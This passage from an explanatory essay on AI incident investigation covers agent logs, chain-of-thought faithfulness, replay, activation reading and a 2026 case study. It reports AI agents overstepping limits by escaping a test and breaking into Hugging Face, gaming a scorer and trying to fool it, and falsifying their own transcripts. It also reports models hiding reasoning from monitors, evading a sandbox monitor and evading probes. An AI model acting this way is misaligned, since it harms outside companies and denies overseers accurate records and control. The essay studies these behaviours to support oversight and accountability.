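Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. The recorder avoids this by keeping the encrypted contents outside the chain. If the company destroys the key, nobody can read the contents, but the fingerprint stays in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because the remaining details, such as times and tool names, might still identify a person. A company could also destroy evidence this way while its log continued to pass every check. The usual remedy is a legal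 hold, which suspends deletion while a dispute is open. NovaFabric supports legal holds, but they can't protect evidence destroyed before someone requests one.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies keep no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest offering such agreements only to customers who meet strict criteria. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want these agreements, but an agent's mistakes there could be among the most harmful. A customer with such an agreement should keep its own log, because the developer will have nothing to give investigators.

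## What can be recorded of a language model's internal state

A complete log of an agent's inputs, commands and results leaves out what the model computed in between. Investigators can learn more about that computation by reading the chain of thought, rerunning the model on the recorded inputs, or examining its activations.

### How often written reasoning omits the reason

The case for storing the chain of thought depends on how often it includes what influenced the model. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

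The researchers used six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks whose scoring had a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but on most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

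Those models are now old and planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes the same problem on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be what produced the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on such tests, but not perfectly.

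Even a low disclosure rate leaves the text useful, because a mention is much stronger evidence than an omission. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a certain document did or did not influence an agent. Suppose also that the reasoning cites such a document in 25% of the cases where it had an influence, and in 1% of the cases where it had none. If the reasoning cites the document, the probability that it had an influence rises to

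0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 96%

If the reasoning doesn't cite it, the probability falls only to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43%

An investigator can learn a lot from a reason that appears in the model's text, but the absence of a reason is only weak evidence that it played no part in what the model did.

The disclosure rate also varies with the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logical puzzles. Its output disclosed harmful hints 94.6% of the time but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave similarly, an investigator should be most careful about influences that looked harmless, such as an outdated setup guide the agent followed.

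Investigators can also test whether a model's written reasoning affected its answer. Researchers have done this by cutting a chain of thought short, inserting mistakes into it and paraphrasing it. Suppose Replit's agent had written that the freeze covered only code. If investigators removed that sentence, reran the agent and it still deleted the database, the sentence was probably not the reason, although the model might have reached the same conclusion again without writing it down.

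### Harder problems without visible steps

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour. They accepted that monitors would miss some misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might be easily lost.

The warning looks right so far. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found that many of the properties that help monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

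One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to Ifeng Tech's *AI has learned "mental arithmetic" and can dodge monitoring too?* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

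An investigator can no longer assume that a model has to write down each step of its reasoning. An agent could work out that a backup exists, or that a command will delete more than the user expects, without writing anything about it.

But most of an agent's work is longer than a 40-minute problem, and it is harder to keep content out of a long chain of thought than a short one. When AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

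Relying on actions alone, without reading the reasoning, has also become less safe. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of the runs. Investigators are better placed than a live monitor because they know that something went wrong and have time to look for it, but the result is still a reason to keep the reasoning text.

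### Why the same input can give different outputs

Replay lets investigators watch a language model act again instead of relying on its self-report, but the model may not do the same thing twice.

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

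Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If the only candidates are "delete" with a score of 2 and "ask" with a score of 1, then at a temperature of 1 the agent deletes 73% of the time and asks 27% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it deletes 88% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

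The random draws come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the recorder keeps the seed, investigators can repeat the same draws. With a temperature of zero there are no random draws, so the output should always be the same, but in practice it often varies.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference this small can change which one scores higher.

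*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order of additions changes mainly because batch sizes vary. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order. Batch size depends on demand, so an answer can depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

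In 2025 the company asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which the model gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, in 992 of them and as New York City in the other eight. The company then rewrote the operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. Morph (2026), a company that sells AI coding tools, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34% in an article with the same title.

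A one-word difference matters more in an agent's session than in a biography, because an agent builds each step on the one before. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 1,000-token answer then has about a 90% chance of coming out identical, while a 100,000-token run has about one chance in 22,000. An investigator who reruns a long session on an ordinary server should therefore expect it to diverge from the original.

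### What replay needs

To give replay a fair chance, someone has to keep all of this:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, the numbers that training set in the network | A later version may behave differently under the same name |
| The full input at every step, as tokens | The agent's software may have shortened or dropped earlier messages |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | They determine the random draws |
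| The software version, the hardware and how requests were batched | They affect rounding |
| Every tool response, in order | The live database or web page has changed since |

The weights are the hardest item for anyone except the developer to secure. Vispute and Kadam's record stores the versions of the agent, the prompt and the model, along with the documents the agent retrieved. Their example lists the model as "codex-5.3". This name is enough only while the provider keeps those weights and serves no others under it.

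An exact replay shows that the records are complete, but it only repeats what the transcript already contains. Investigators usually learn more from many varied runs. If an agent has probability *p* of deleting the database in a given situation, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. A company that reruns the session ten times without seeing the failure has therefore shown very little, though it may be tempted to announce that it could not reproduce it.

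Investigators can also feed the recorded text to the model and, without sampling, read off the probability it gave to each token the agent wrote. If "delete" had a probability of 2%, the company was unlucky and other sessions like it will mostly end well, whereas at 98% nearly every such session would have ended the same way.

### Storing or recomputing activations

The same method recovers the activations. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a long list of numbers. Take a model with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 numbers of two bytes. Storing them takes

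80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

for every token, or about 1.3 MB. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much room:

| Record | Per token | Run of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text | About 4 bytes | 0.4 MB |
| Activations of one layer | 16,384 bytes | 1.6 GB |
| Activations of all 80 layers | 1,310,720 bytes | 131 GB |

The total would be larger still if the recorder also kept the intermediate results inside each layer. Recording one serious incident is feasible, because 131 GB fits on a laptop. Henry (2026) writes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that keeping everything a model computes isn't feasible, and that is true for a whole service, since a company whose models process a billion tokens a day would fill about 1.3 million GB daily.

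Recording the activations is also mostly unnecessary. In an ordinary language model, the activations at each token depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so anyone with the same weights and the recorded tokens can recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. These differences do less harm here than in a replay that generates the text again, because the recorded tokens are fixed and rounding cannot change them.

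A model of this size has about 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB at two bytes each. The activations for 107,000 tokens take up about as much space, but a developer needs only one copy of the weights for all transcripts. A developer that keeps the text and the weights can therefore recompute the activations later, with almost no extra storage.

Recomputation fails if the transcript is incomplete or if the developer has deleted the weights or refuses to run them. To guard against this, a recorder could store one layer's activations for the last 200 tokens before each risky command, which would take only 3.3 MB per command. But the activations are of little use without the model that produced them, since most methods of interpreting them require running that model.

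### Translating activations into text

Lindsey's update explains why Anthropic now wants to read activations for this purpose. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from mainly seeking a full account of how neural networks work towards safety research that could have an effect within 18 months. It did so partly because Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such cases "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted".

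*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the team's tools, the natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations at one token from one layer and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor estimates the original activations from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

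The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out 20 to 40 percent of the variation. A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. The researchers keep the descriptions readable by first training both parts on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far.

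The tool has already helped with one case that resembles an accident investigation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the tool's descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

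This is good evidence because the investigators used the descriptions to decide where to look and then confirmed the fault in the data. An NTSB team might similarly hear an odd sound on the voice recorder and then find the broken part.

Some of the tool's other findings do not involve a fault. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's descriptions indicated Claude had registered it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers use to test models, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this recognition 16% of the time, though Claude never wrote that it was being tested. This would matter to investigators because a model that treats a real database as part of a test may be more likely to delete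 it.

### Checking the translation

The descriptions are sometimes wrong. One, for a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Investigators can catch an invented quotation by checking the transcript, but they can't check for an invented motive this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, such as a king from the right dynasty whom the text never named. They also found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and look for independent confirmation.

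Further training may not fix this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that as training with the standard method went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Their own training method kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

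Another objection is that a verbalizer might only be guessing the nearby text and writing a plausible comment on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a relevant test on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalizer's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A tool that only copied the text could not have done this, although a good guesser might have worked out "moon" from the hints.

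The verbalizers in that test were made for the original models, not the altered copies. This matters because companies often train a model further, and an investigator may have no verbalizer made for the new version. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizers the difference between the original and altered models' activations, and recovered the secret word for most of the altered models.

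Even a correct description of an internal state may not explain what the model does. The researchers at Anthropic varied how closely prompts resembled tests, and the descriptions changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between a test and real use. But a state can track something without affecting the model's behavior, just as a car's clock tracks the time without affecting how the car drives.

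To show that an internal state affects behaviour, investigators have to change the state and see whether the behaviour changes. For the rabbit couplet, the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then dropped the rabbit and ended the line differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". This is evidence of a causal link in a nursery rhyme, but it falls far short of explaining an agent's decision after 100 hours of work.

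Henry describes a more serious example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. When researchers weakened the activations associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of cases with some settings. Changing the activations in random directions did not have this effect. An investigator could use the same method to rerun an incident with one internal state weakened and test whether that state affected the outcome.

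### Cheaper and more checkable readings

Natural language autoencoders generate hundreds of tokens for every token they process, so Anthropic considers them impractical for whole transcripts. This is less of a problem for an investigation than for live monitoring, because an investigation can focus on the tokens just before an incident. If each token took 300 tokens to describe, a run of 100,000 tokens would take 30 million, but the 200 tokens before a deletion would take 60,000.

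A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, and storing its scores takes much less space than storing the activations themselves. A recorder could store ten scores in about 20 bytes per token. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games its scoring instead of doing the task, and probes that can detect it in real time. Henry favours probes as a compromise between recording everything and recording nothing. However, probes detect only what someone thought of beforehand, and Henry notes that researchers with access to a probe or control over the training have trained models to evade it completely. If the text and weights are preserved, investigators can train a new probe after an accident, when they know what to look for.

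*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) presents a tool that generates example texts expected to produce a given pattern of activations. These examples are easier to check than a description of the pattern, because investigators can run them through the model and measure whether they produce it. People still have to decide what the successful examples have in common.

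### Keeping what nobody can read yet

These tools don't yet give investigators anything as readable as the steps in Uber's driving log. In an Anthropic test, an automated auditor looked for a hidden motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in under 3% with other tools. Lindsey writes that tools for translating activations are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence, although Anthropic already uses monitors based on them.

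Researchers disagree about how much methods for reading a model's internal state will improve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift at Google DeepMind away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, a year before Anthropic's. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is much more hopeful and argues that people can already understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry points out that the evidence for the largest models is still preliminary. An investigator who understood most neurons individually would still need to find out which of them mattered in a particular decision.

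This uncertainty is a good reason to preserve the records now. The NTSB explained the crash of United 585 only ten years later, using what it had learned from other accidents. If an AI developer keeps the exact tokens and weights from a serious incident, investigators could recompute the activations years later and interpret them with better tools. If the developer deletes the weights when it retires the model, investigators will have only the text.

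## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: an investigation from agents' transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

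OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought, whereas nobody outside Replit saw the log of the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The researchers describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They were not paid, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

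The agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI's copy contained 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI provided the transcripts in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Share of the agents' activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 | Not yet known |
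| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% |

Both shares come from checking one record against the other. OpenAI calculated the 30% after a smaller check by the investigators suggested that most of the activity was missing. On the last visit, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of six more. If OpenAI had provided only transcripts, the investigators could not have used this method to tell how many were missing.

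OpenAI had assembled the smaller set of transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, but most of the larger set by searching for any agent that had used the board. With the larger set, the investigators could follow the agents' projects over several days. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" on the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

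### What the agents wrote about their reasons

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. One of them started the message board late on 8 July, and 53 agents had posted on it within three hours. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July. On 11 July, hundreds switched from other projects to the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in total.

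The agents' messages showed that they had worked out how to produce the test's answers within hours of starting the board. They assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they looked for information about how it worked in order to fool it. Many press reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A log of actions alone would have fitted that explanation, because it would have shown agents downloading private datasets.

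That assumption was false because OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts. Without the written reasoning, investigators would have struggled to explain why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company.

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment:

| Stated reason | Agents |
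|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons, so the table does not show which mattered most. In a separate classification, the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives often overlapped. The scorer seems to have been the main motive, but the percentages are rough.

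The reasoning also helped distinguish an agent that misunderstood its limits from one that ignored them. Investigators of the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot could not make that distinction without its logs. In the 2026 incident, one agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A clearer instruction would probably not have stopped that agent.

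A log of actions also omits options that an agent considered and rejected. One agent declined to join the attack after describing it as malicious. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). In all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did. One wrote that it was not its task to report exposed login details.

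Written reasoning can omit what influenced a model, so the agents' stated reasons may not be the real ones. The agents' messages and actions broadly support the stated reasons. But about 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among hundreds of independent witnesses.

### Missing times, lost activity and unexplained endings

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and then, *n* entries later, the time *t*₂, they placed the *k*-th entry at

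*t*₁ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Suppose the two times are 14:00 and 14:10, with 20 entries between them. The fifth entry would get the time 14:02:30. If one of the first five entries was a program that ran for eight minutes, the fifth entry's true time would be after 14:08.

The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test probably overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster together. The estimates are good enough to show which day a project started, but often not which of two agents had an idea first. The BEA could align Air France 447's recordings to about a tenth of a second. An agent recorder could easily avoid the problem by storing the time of every action.

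Some activity was missing altogether. The agents also communicated outside the main board, though apparently not much. Their computing environments sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from the transcript but left messages on the board. One agent found messages it had posted before a reset and wrote that it did not remember sending them.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. All 11 that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents discussing a shared deadline, so they think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they do not know which process. They also do not know whether the agents would have fooled the scorer. The software that managed the test may have logged why the runs ended, and a recorder for agents should store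 that information with the transcript.

### Records within the agents' reach

The investigators examined transcripts and estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. A recorder must therefore be outside the control of the system it records. A tamper-evident log would not be enough, because it would also preserve entries that were false when written.

Pilots can cut the power to a cockpit voice recorder, but they cannot make it record words that nobody said. An agent's recorder needs similar protection against false entries. It could run on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach and collect data from the network and the servers that run the model, instead of from software inside the agent's environment.

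The message board was not fully secure either. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control of the system hosting it to delete messages fairly easily, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but could not rule it out.

### Too much to read

Most of the transcripts were very long, many of them millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the whole set contained almost two billion words. Reading it full time at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65 years.

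The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. These AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". One reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious upload without making clear that the upload's harmless-looking label was deceptive.

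The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by the AI readers but were not confident they would have detected it. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they could not have done the work in six days without AI, so the realistic alternative was for people to read a much smaller sample. It might be better to have models from two developers read the same transcripts and have people check the passages where the models disagree. Both models could still make the same mistake, but neither developer's model would be the only one reviewing its own conduct.

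### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. However, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well it responded. An air accident investigation with similar limits would examine the cockpit but not the airline's training or maintenance. According to Jackson and Ford, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and another team found related activity on 27 June. Forlini reported that OpenAI conceded in its 37-page report that early signals could have led to a faster response. The outside investigators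 did not check that report, so the public must rely mainly on the company's account of how it handled the warnings.

They also had no access to the unreleased model behind most of the agents, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not replay the incident with that model or examine its activations. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted weights and the transcripts, someone may be able to do both later.

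OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

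Later evidence suggests the limits on scope mattered. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Agents on the main board sometimes posted under the wrong name, so investigators would need OpenAI's transcripts to confirm where these posts came from.

### The comparison with air accidents

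Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel companies to hand over documents, according to Common Dreams' *Experts Call for New Federal Investigative Agency Amid Rogue AI Breakouts* (2026). Jackson and Ford make a similar complaint about voluntary access, pointing out that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The two systems differ in these ways:

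| | Serious air accident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | A state authority | OpenAI, by choice |
| Who selects the investigators | The authority | OpenAI |
| What they may examine | The recorders, without restriction, and other relevant evidence | The data OpenAI provided, on seven agreed questions |
| Who decides what to publish | The authority, within the law | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |

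Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them far more access than the Key Largo plaintiffs got from Tesla. It brought them in during its own inquiry, provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when they reported gaps.

This praise is compatible with the critics' case. Cotra, one of the three investigators, also argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer data or invite outsiders. The access OpenAI gave is a good model for what investigators should receive, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse to give it.

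An AI version of the NTSB would have to work faster than the original, which took four and a half years to report on USAir 427. In that time, a developer would probably have replaced the model several times. The agency could publish early findings within weeks, as air accident investigators often do, and then continue the full inquiry. It would also need its own computers and AI models to read transcripts, so that it didn't depend on the company under investigation for them.

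### Moves towards independent investigation

Existing reporting rules did little to produce an independent inquiry. California officials said the incident fell below the threshold in the state's reporting law, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those that happen during training and testing. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This protection would resemble aviation's safeguards for witness statements, but it would have to be narrow enough that a company could not escape liability just by reporting first.

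Members of Congress from both parties have pressed OpenAI for answers. Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not explained what happened to the login details and data its agents took. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' access, and called for mandatory independent audits. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Congress can compel testimony and documents, but it has no standing staff of accident investigators.

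In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. The White House's AI task force responded by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. With a duty to disclose, the government would learn that an incident had happened, but the duty would not by itself give outsiders access to the transcripts.

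Any new investigators would also have to develop their own methods. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that no standards exist for AI incident reports or for the analysis that follows. They warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this.

Government investigators would not automatically be independent either. Staff at the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Air accident investigators are independent of the aviation regulator, and an AI investigator would need to be equally independent of any office that approves models or promotes the industry.
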